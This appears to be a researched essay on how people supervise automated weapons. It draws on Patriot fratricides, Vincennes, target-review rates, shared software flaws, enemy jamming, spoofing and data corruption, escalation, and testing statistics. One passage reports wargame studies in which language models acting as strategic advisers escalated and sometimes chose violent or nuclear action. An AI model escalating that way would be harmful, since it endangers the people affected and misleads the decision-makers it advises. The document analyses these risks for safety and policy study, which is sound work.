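### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units killed three friendly airmen in two incidents. In the better documented one, over Kuwait on 22 March, a US battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry.

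As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the criteria that Patriot's software used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. Patriot also sent the aircraft a coded identification query and received no answer, most likely because a power fault had disabled the Tornado's transponder, which answers such queries, without any warning in the cockpit.

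A Patriot control station displays its computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. On 22 March, the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The target was actually a Tornado aircraft. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed extremely dangerous because they thought a missile was about to hit them.

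A minute is more than many air defence crews get, so lack of time was only part of the problem. The crew also had little evidence that the software had not already used. The software had counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the missing reply was not independent confirmation, although it might have looked like it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

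On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. This time the software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, and changing the launchers from standby to ready was enough to make them fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to the military investigation, two batteries had misidentified the jet and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary did not describe the violations or give a reason for the misidentification. This makes it much harder to tell whether a better-prepared supervisor could have saved White than it is in the Tornado case, where the crew followed the rules.

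US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in that campaign, nine of them Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, yet 18% of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. Because coalition flights so outnumbered enemy missiles, a very low error rate still produced a large share of false alarms, as with a detector for rare targets.

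Hawley traces the deaths to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. Instead, the Army taught them to react quickly and trust the system "without question". The Army's own inquiry called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

Some of the changes that followed were simple. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended checking every aircraft's transponder by radio after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that a cockpit warning would come on for any kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot's major actions, supported by new software,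 displays and training. The Army then developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to fix many of the problems, and Hawley's team worked with the Army on design and training. The two official reports came out too early to measure whether crews became better at catching errors.

### When the machine is right and the crew is wrong

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and fired at the airliner about seven minutes after it took off.

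Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected its output. That is probably too strong, because military aircraft can also transmit a civilian code, so the code alone did not establish what the aircraft was. The crew also seem to have misread the data under stress, rather than read it correctly and disbelieved it. A clearer display would help with misreading but not necessarily with disbelief.

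The case supports the argument that machines can avoid some human errors. Fear or the expectation of an attack will not make a simple program that compares successive altitude readings mistake a climb for a descent. But software can still misidentify an aircraft, as the Patriot software did when it applied its criteria exactly as programmed and a Tornado met them. Counting the deaths does not show whether people or machines are safer, because the two crews faced different situations and nobody tested the alternative in either. A fair comparison would test people, software and the two together on the same recorded cases, including rare and confusing ones.

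Software can also check people instead of replacing them. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former platoon leader in the US Army's Rangers describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was near, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

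He still opposes letting machines make the final decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend. His own case better supports using software as a second opinion than it shows that human judgement is reliable. He also suggests that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as high altitude, open ocean and structured airspace. The Patriot cases are a reason not to rely too much on that distinction, because the software failed in an orderly sky full of friendly aircraft.

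### Reviewing a thousand targets a day

A person who approves targets from a list has an advantage over the crew of a Patriot battery, because nothing happens until the person consents. The difficulty is the number of targets. In an AFP report of November 2026 carried by Gulf News, the security analyst Jean-Marc Rickli said that US forces had engaged "as many as 1,000 targets per day" in Iran that year. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets. It got information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

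It is tempting to conclude that nobody can have checked 1,000 targets a day properly. The rate alone does not show this, because the time for each target also depends on the number of reviewers:

time per target = reviewers × hours each reviewer works / targets

If each reviewer works ten hours a day on nothing else and each target needs only one reviewer, the results are:

| Reviewers | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
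|---|---|
| 20 | 12 minutes |
| 200 | 2 hours |
| 2,000 | 20 hours |

The first and last rows correspond to real staffs, but neither is the staff that worked on Iran. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Twenty people may be able to review targets well if the software mainly collects and sorts data, but the smaller staff lacks a safeguard if the software replaced people who used to question the evidence.

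The daily rate also does not show when staff reviewed each target. They may have studied an air base for months before the war, while a mobile missile launcher that a drone found that morning might get only a few minutes. An average review time across the two would be a poor estimate for either.

More time also does not guarantee a better review. A person who spends 12 minutes on the same image the software used, with the software's label already on it, may learn less than a person who spends two minutes on a separate source. If 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and reviewers with ample time notice 80% of the errors and judge 70% of those correctly, they will remove 56 wrong targets and approve the other 44.

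In the same AFP report, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement instead of providing a "rubber stamp". The share of targets that reviewers reject cannot show whether they do, because a low share could mean either a good list or careless reviewers. Armed forces could learn more by planting known errors on the list during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. They could then compare the result with the time and evidence reviewers had for each target.

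Israel's military used the Lavender software in Gaza to generate recommendations from databases of suspected fighters. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and say that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. They cite only one newspaper investigation for this, so the question remains open. If they are right, the most important human decision was what level of confidence to require, and a careful reviewer further down the chain could only partly make up for a bad choice.

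### Comparing the remedies

Training can improve both noticing and judging. The West Point experiment is encouraging, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also fully trained. Its training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, not on spotting false alarms. Hawley quotes a Defense Science Board recommendation that crews practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such exercises would be more useful if the system were sometimes right, because a crew that practised only on the system's errors might learn to distrust it.

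A supervisor can check the machine's output against independent evidence. In the Tornado case, a link to headquarters could have provided it. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs against automation bias encourage people to verify the output themselves, and that simplistic explanations from the system can increase misplaced trust. However, consulting a second source takes time, and jamming may make it unavailable.

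Designers have to provide for that evidence early. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that if operators can comment on software only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and confusing displays and accidents become more likely.

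Supervising fewer systems mainly gives each person more time for each decision. Suppose each drone needs a decision every five minutes and a proper check takes 30 seconds. One drone takes up 10% of the supervisor's time, five take up half and ten take up all of it. Even with five, two drones will sometimes need a decision at the same moment. Reducing the number of drones per supervisor also requires more staff, which undermines one of the main reasons for buying autonomous systems.

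*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) objects that close control amounts to micro-management as robots become more autonomous. It proposes that people command robots more as officers command soldiers, by setting the purpose and limits of a mission and leaving the details to the robots. This would let one person direct many more robots. But a commander who is not watching individual attacks cannot stop a wrong one that falls within the limits.

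The remaining remedy is to make refusal the default, so that the weapon holds fire unless the supervisor approves. Take the supervisor from the first calculation, who reaches a decision in time in half of all cases, and suppose that this person never rejects a correct target. A wrong attack now goes ahead only if the supervisor decides in time and also fails to notice or correctly judge the error:

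0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.22

| Default | Wrong attacks stopped, out of 100 | Correct attacks lost, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire unless the supervisor objects | 28 | 0 |
| Hold fire unless the supervisor approves | 78 | 50 |

With the same person and machine, changing the default stops almost three times as many wrong attacks but also blocks half of the correct ones. That may be acceptable for a drone attacking a parked truck, which another drone can attack later, but a ship that failed to fire at half of the incoming missiles would probably sink.

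The benefit also depends on the supervisor's willingness to let targets go. A crew that loses half of its correct attacks will come under pressure to approve faster. If it starts approving everything immediately, both figures in the second row fall to zero.

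## How one fault or enemy interference can affect many machines

If an armed force loads the same software onto 100 drones, they all have the same flaws, and conditions that make one drone fail will probably make the others fail too. Human supervisors vary more, so when one is hurried and approves a wrong target, the person at the next screen may still get a similar case right.

### The same average with a different pattern

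Suppose a force sends out 100 drones, and each has a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target, whatever the others do. Now suppose instead that all 100 share a flaw, and that each mission has a 1% chance of meeting the conditions that trigger it in every drone. The average number of errors is the same:

independent errors: 100 × 0.01 = 1 per mission

shared flaw: 0.01 × 100 = 1 per mission

| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
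|---|---|---|
| Chance of no errors in a mission | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of at least 10 errors | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance of 100 errors | Practically zero | 1% |

The shared flaw is also harder to find. Independent errors would almost certainly show up within five missions, but the shared flaw has a 61% chance of staying hidden through 50 (0.99⁵⁰). A force could therefore trust the drones because of a good record that is weak evidence about the worst case.

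The Center for a New American Security's 2016 report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* argues that people vary more than machines do. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. But human errors are not fully independent, because soldiers share training and orders. For example, the US Army taught all its Patriot crews to trust the system.

When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, a shared software flaw shut down all their onboard computer systems, according to CNAS, which cites a retired general's television account. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to crossing it. The pilots got back to Hawaii by following their tanker aircraft, which ran different software.

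Older software, like an AI model, could repeat one error on many machines. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the battery had local problems, such as missing identification codes, but the broad criteria that classified the Tornado as a missile were part of Patriot's software. A day later, according to CNAS, an F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked on to his aircraft. People limited the damage by putting the launchers on standby. An article in Small Wars Journal draws too sharp a contrast between the Tornado shootdown, which it attributes to a single battery's identification system, and an AI failure, which it says would recur on every machine running the same model.

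Using two different programs makes the worst case less likely. If 50 drones run one program and 50 run another, and each program has an independent 1% chance of a flaw causing errors in all 50 of its drones, the chance of 100 errors falls from 1% to 0.01%. But the chance of at least 50 errors rises from 1% to almost 2%, because either program's flaw could cause them.

Separately written programs may also fail together. In an experiment that the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Two AI models trained on the same pictures could also fail on the same inputs.

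One large advantage of identical software is that engineers can remove a flaw from every machine with a single correction, whereas an army has to retrain its people one by one. But someone must first notice and understand the flaw, and the correction does not help machines that are already out of contact.

### When nobody can recall the machines

CNAS uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do between starting to fail and being stopped. That harm depends on the weapon's power, range, ammunition and speed, and on how long people need to intervene.

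Compare two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, while Israel's Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. Suppose a force launches one weapon every three minutes, and each stays up for its full flight time. The number in the air at any moment is:

weapons in the air = flight time / time between launches

HARM: 4.5 / 3 = 1.5

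Harpy: 150 / 3 = 50

If the commander discovers a targeting fault and stops all launches immediately, one or two HARMs would still be in flight, compared with 50 Harpies. CNAS notes that the commander may not be able to recall a Harpy. Each Harpy can hit at most one wrong target, but a reusable drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

A working communications link can let people correct a fault during a mission. The Mayflower, an uncrewed ship, abandoned its first attempt to cross the Atlantic when a metal coupling on its generator failed, then succeeded on its second despite an electrical fault. An article in War on the Rocks credits constant contact with a team on shore for catching both problems before they became catastrophic. The ship needed the link even on the successful voyage, when its sensors and learned software worked without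 a fault. However, nobody was trying to jam the link, and supervisors have far more time to respond to a fault on a slow ship than on a missile.

Communication links in a group of drones tend to fail together. One jammer can cut off every drone within its range, and a single relay aircraft may carry the messages for the whole group. If each of 100 drones had an independent 10% chance of losing contact, a commander could expect to recall about 90. If one jammer has a 10% chance of cutting off the whole group, the commander can usually recall all 100 but sometimes none. Losing the link also cuts off the video and status reports that would show something was wrong.

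### How an enemy can disturb the loop

Chance events can trigger a shared flaw, but an enemy will look for the conditions that trigger it. The enemy can attack each part of the feedback loop in a different way.

| Part of the loop | Interference | Possible effect on a group |
|---|---|---|
| Link to people | Jamming | Every drone in range loses contact at once |
| Position estimate | False navigation signals, or *spoofing* | Every receiver that accepts the signals calculates a wrong position |
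| Detector | Decoys or altered appearance | Every copy makes the same misidentification |
| Control policy | Provoking a predictable response | The group reacts in a way the enemy expects |
| Data and software | Corrupted training pictures, maps or updates | Every machine that uses them inherits the fault |

Jamming makes a drone's receiver lose its satellite signal, which the drone's software can usually detect. Spoofing makes the receiver produce a position that looks normal but is wrong, so the drone can cross its geofence without detecting the breach.

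A detector responds to patterns in an image, so it may mistake a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, for a real vehicle. Camouflage can also make it miss a real vehicle. In the 2026 test by Stein and colleagues, foliage, netting and special covers lowered a detector's score by almost 30 points out of 100.

More drones would not necessarily make up for that loss. If a detector recognises a covered vehicle 60% of the time and two drones err independently, at least one will recognise it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). But two identical detectors that view the vehicle from a similar angle may succeed or fail together, which would leave the rate near 60%. An enemy who captured and studied a drone might also find changes to a vehicle's appearance that work better than ordinary camouflage.

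A high confidence score offers little protection against misidentification. CNAS describes a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines as familiar objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Those networks are old, so the result does not give an error rate for current ones.

Corrupted software can reach machines that are far from the enemy. In 2015 two researchers showed that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles because the weakness was in their shared software. Armed forces keep tighter control over their networks, but they also send maps, target descriptions and updates to many machines from a few central places.

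### Defences and their limits

Several types of sensor used together are harder to deceive than one. An inflatable tank may look real in a colour image but have the wrong heat pattern, and comparing camera images of the ground with a stored map can reveal a false satellite position. The benefit depends on how the software combines the results. If it accepts a target when any one sensor reports a match, each extra sensor gives the enemy another way to cause a false alarm. If it requires every sensor to report a match, the failure of one can stop the attack.

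Software can also check whether readings are consistent with one another and with the laws of physics. If a satellite receiver reports that a drone with a top speed of 30 m/s has moved 2 km in ten seconds, the report must be wrong. But the check needs tolerance because even working sensors are noisy. If it receives ten readings a second and rejects only 0.3% of valid ones, it will still reject a valid reading about every half-minute, so the software cannot treat each rejection as an attack. The check also cannot detect false information that agrees with all the other evidence.

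Digital signatures let a machine verify that an update came from an approved sender and that nobody changed it on the way. An update containing an honest mistake still passes this check. Loading an update onto a few machines first can reveal such mistakes, but it leaves the rest with the old version for longer.

A safe fallback covers cases in which the other defences fail. A drone might hold fire and return home when it loses contact or its sensors disagree. Holding fire is usually safer for attack weapons, though not for a ship's defences. The fallback also gives the enemy an incentive to trigger it, because jamming could send a whole group of drones home without any being shot down. A fallback that relies on satellite navigation for the return also fails when the signals are false.

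### When two autonomous forces react to each other

Two machines can produce a dangerous result even if neither has a fault and nobody interferes with them. Suppose one side's software answers each attack with 1.5 times as much force, while the other side's answers with 0.8 times as much. A full exchange multiplies the level of force by:

1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2

After ten exchanges, the force is about six times its original level. If each exchange takes three seconds, this takes half a minute, possibly less time than a commander needs to receive the first report. The fight escalated even though the second side had programmed restraint. Its engineers could not have predicted this from their own software, because the result depends on both sides' numbers and an enemy will keep its number secret. If the first side had used 1.2, the product would have been 0.96 and the exchange would have died down.

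The usual analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost nearly 10% in minutes. According to CNAS, US regulators traced the start to an automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices fell. That explanation is disputed. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers attributed the crash to a combination of causes. In most accounts, automated trading at least made the fall worse.

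Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 these "circuit breakers" tripped more than 1,000 times. CNAS points out that war has no referee who can stop both sides. After the crash, the exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which has no equivalent in war.

Another difference makes war less prone to such a spiral. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, but a missile takes time to arrive and a launcher eventually runs out of missiles. The comparison with trading is therefore strongest for cyber operations, electronic jamming and close-range defensive weapons, and weaker for forces hundreds of kilometres apart.

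Each side could build in its own circuit breaker, such as a rule that its weapons stop after a set number of shots until a person approves more. A commander may hesitate to use such a rule if the enemy might not have one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why an agreement to use such rules would be hard to check. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons from its warheads, but no comparable measurement shows how an AI system will behave.

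### What wargames have found

The best-known evidence that speed can cause accidental escalation comes from a wargame that RAND, a US research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, which is risky because a setting meant as a message to the enemy's leaders also changes what the machines may do without human approval. But RAND calls its work exploratory, and one game cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

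*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The teams first recommended when the ships could fire and how they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the briefing described the weapon as highly accurate and its crew as well trained.

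In the second-stage scenario, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo, and China's attitude affected their choices. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect on the teams' first-stage recommendations.

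It is worrying if experts give the same advice for an accurate weapon and an inaccurate one. But with only about 24 teams on each side of each comparison, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also could not measure how likely an accident was, because the researchers scripted the misfire. And the game tested how people respond to a machine's mistake, not how two machines react to each other.

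Results from other games are mixed. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports randomised crisis games from early 2023 in which a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the danger may change as people gain experience with AI, and that stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on whether each could still retaliate after an attack.

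Several researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 experiment in which all five models tested escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that none of three models chose to accommodate the opponent or surrender. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), however, AI players representing two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war until the experimenters raised the stakes. League and Dawson warn that such studies often have few runs and many uncontrolled variables.

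These simulations are better evidence about using a chatbot as a strategic adviser than about autonomous weapons. They are also poor substitutes for games with people. When Lamparth and colleagues had language models play the Taiwan crisis, describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. The argument that fast weapons could cause accidental escalation still rests mainly on reasoning about feedback, one exploratory wargame and an analogy with finance.

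### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are *complex*, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expected, and *tightly coupled*, meaning a failure spreads before anyone can intervene.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its warning light. Rising pressure then opened another valve, which stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

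CNAS applies the theory to the Patriot missile that killed a US Navy pilot in 2003. It says electromagnetic interference probably created a false missile track, the crew readied the launchers without realising that the system would fire automatically, and the missile may then have found the nearby jet with its own seeker. The military investigation instead found that two batteries had misidentified the jet. If CNAS is right, better target recognition alone might not have saved the pilot.

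Critics point to organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, most often the US Navy with its nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy introduced a strict certification programme called SUBSAFE, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. *Machine Failing* explains that researchers attribute such records to how these organisations work: they habitually learn from small failures, respect expertise, and are willing to let experienced people on the spot depart from procedure.

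That record is strong evidence that accidents are more likely in some organisations than in others, but it is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Submarine crews practise for years with equipment that changes slowly, while an AI model may change with each update. A drone that nobody can contact also has no experienced operator to step in. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of five American nuclear missiles. He had only minutes, but he was able to use knowledge that the warning system lacked. He judged the warning to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The warning had been caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

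A weakness of Perrow's theory is that it doesn't predict when or how often accidents will happen, so a long run without one can't disprove it. Figures for software errors are more concrete. According to CNAS, rigorous testing can reduce coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At those rates, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most may be harmless. NASA teams reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's 500,000 lines to zero, but their method takes too much labour for much larger programs, and it couldn't prevent the hardware failures that destroyed two shuttles.

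Some accidents fit neither side of this debate. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Over about 100 hours of continuous operation, a small timing error in the software had grown to a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 m. *Machine Failing* stresses that specialists understood the error and had already written a correction. They did not treat it as urgent because they assumed crews would not run the computer for that long without restarting it.

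The flaw was therefore no mystery, and a better safety culture among the battery's crew could not have solved it. *Machine Failing* attributes the flaw to the distance between soldiers and the contractors who wrote the software, and cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage. The argument is persuasive for Dhahran but will not help with a fault that neither users nor developers could have foreseen.

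Commanders can reduce the damage from an unforeseen fault by loosening the coupling. Suppose they send the 100 drones in ten waves of ten and check the results of each wave before launching the next. If the shared flaw appears, it causes ten errors instead of 100. But the pauses between waves give the enemy time to react, and air defences that 100 drones would overwhelm may easily stop ten. The method also works only if someone can see what the first wave hit, which is difficult when the drones send nothing back.

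## Testing, military rules and law

When drones send no data back, whoever launches them makes the last human decision in the attack. That person must decide before launch what a pilot could decide in flight: which types of target the drones may attack, where, for how long, how many times, and when they must stop. Someone must also be accountable for those choices.

### What a commander decides before launch

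The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Three of its duties protect civilians during an attack:

- *Distinction* means aiming only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects.
- *Proportionality*, as described earlier, means not attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage.
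- *Precaution* means doing what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

All three duties appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts versions of all three.

| Decision before launch | What it settles | Duty it mainly serves |
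|---|---|---|
| Target type | What the software may attack | Distinction |
| Area | Where the commander must check for civilians | Distinction and precaution |
| Duration | How long that check must stay valid | Precaution and proportionality |
| Number of engagements | How much harm one launch can do | Proportionality |
| Conditions for stopping | When the weapon must break off | Precaution |
| Who answers | Whose decision an investigator will examine | All three |

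Target type alone is not enough to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, because an object's legal status depends on its use. A detector may give the same label to a fuel tank at an army depot, which is normally a lawful target, and to the same model at a petrol station, which normally is not. The commander therefore has to separate them by area.

Proportionality depends heavily on when a strike happens. Suppose a drone carrying four small missiles is authorized to attack ammunition trucks on a road, and each civilian near a truck has a 25% chance of dying in a strike. The number of civilians near each truck rises from one at dawn to twelve when a market opens, so the expected civilian deaths per strike rise from 0.25 to 3.

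expected deaths at dawn = 4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1

expected deaths during the market = 4 × 12 × 0.25 = 12

The law sets no numerical limit on "excessive" civilian harm, but a commander who accepts one expected civilian death to destroy four trucks has not accepted the twelve deaths expected once a nearby market opens. A timer that ends the drone's mission before the market opens keeps the commander's original judgement valid. Without a timer, the commander has to judge the launch by the harm expected in the worst hour when the drone might strike.

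The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to meet with a drone that nobody can contact. Much depends on what counts as "the attack", which is disputed. If the launch is the attack, a commander can carry out most of the duties beforehand, provided the limits are tight. If each strike is a separate attack, someone should judge each one, which nobody can do without contact with the drone. The two readings have nearly the same result for a missile that flies for a minute, but they can lead to opposite conclusions for a Harpy that circles for more than two hours.

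### Who answers for a wrong strike

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose makers cannot predict their behaviour. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon killed prisoners, its programmers might have warned that it could make mistakes, the officer who launched it would not have chosen those victims, and punishing a machine would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, and that using such weapons would therefore be unethical.

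The usual reply is that people remain answerable for what they did. An officer who launches a weapon without knowing how it will behave has chosen to take that risk. A developer who hides a defect or falsifies a test is answerable for doing so. The state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, whatever equipment they use. The Department of Defense likewise says in its AI principles that its personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.

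This reply is strongest for states, because a state can owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime. But the state may not admit that it owes anything. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655.

The reply is weaker in criminal law, where a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. If an officer uses a well-tested drone within its limits and it hits a bus, probably nobody has committed a crime. The same is true when a pilot makes an honest mistake, so that part of the gap is not new. Autonomy widens the gap when nobody has measured how often the weapon errs, because a prosecutor then cannot show that anyone knew the risk. Officers could therefore be better protected from prosecution if their force tests less.

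Good records reduce that problem. Under Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code they generate with AI, and a person must review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. With these records, an investigator could at least trace a bad decision to the team that made it.

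The wrong person can also be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a system they barely controlled. Naming a responsible officer before launch is fair only if that officer knows the test results and has the authority to refuse.

### What a clean test record proves

Officers can know a weapon's error rate only from trials, and rare errors take a surprising number of trials to rule out. If a weapon fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

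(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The limits given earlier for the dogfighting agent and the F-16's collision-avoidance system come from the same calculation.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 launches at that rate |
|---|---|---|
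| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, but the trials cannot establish this. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1% bound. They may prefer to correct the fault and test again. That is reasonable if they restart the count from zero, because the corrected weapon is a new version.

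The bound also holds only for the conditions tested. Three hundred clean trials spread evenly over ten kinds of weather leave 30 for each, which supports a rate below about 10% in any one of them. Two light levels, three kinds of weather, four types of terrain and five kinds of camouflage make 120 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 36,000 trials. Flying past the same parked truck 300 times adds little evidence, because the trials are far from independent.

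An enemy can also make a weapon fail more often than it did in tests by choosing the conditions. For example, a weapon's detector might work perfectly except that it mistakes one pattern of netting for a missile launcher. If 1% of the trials include that netting, the weapon fails in 1% of them. If the enemy then drapes the netting over empty sheds, the weapon fails every time it encounters one. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" for this reason, but testers can only test for tricks they think of.

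Simulation can supply 30,000 trials cheaply, but the results only bound the failure rate in the simulator, which may leave out conditions that cause failures in real use. Simulation is very useful for finding faults, since a single failure is enough to reveal a fault, but it is much weaker as proof that none remain.

The directive sets no figure for how low the rate should be. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Testers therefore need a legal judgement as well as a count of hits to decide whether a trial was a failure.

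### Updates and weapons that keep learning

A test result applies only to the version tested. Retraining a detector changes millions of parameters at once, and can improve its performance on some images while reducing it on others. In the European test on military footage, extra training on drone images raised a detector's score on aerial images but lowered its score on ground-level images by 8 points.

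A force that updates its drones every month and wants 300 fresh trials each time needs 3,600 trials a year. Engineers can save most of that effort by replaying stored sensor data through the new version and flying only the cases where its output has changed. This catches old faults that have returned, but not new faults in situations that nobody recorded.

The Department of Defense's directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software with new data. It also requires further testing of changes made after the first operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features still work. These requirements conflict in wartime, when an enemy may change its camouflage in a week and proper trials may take longer.

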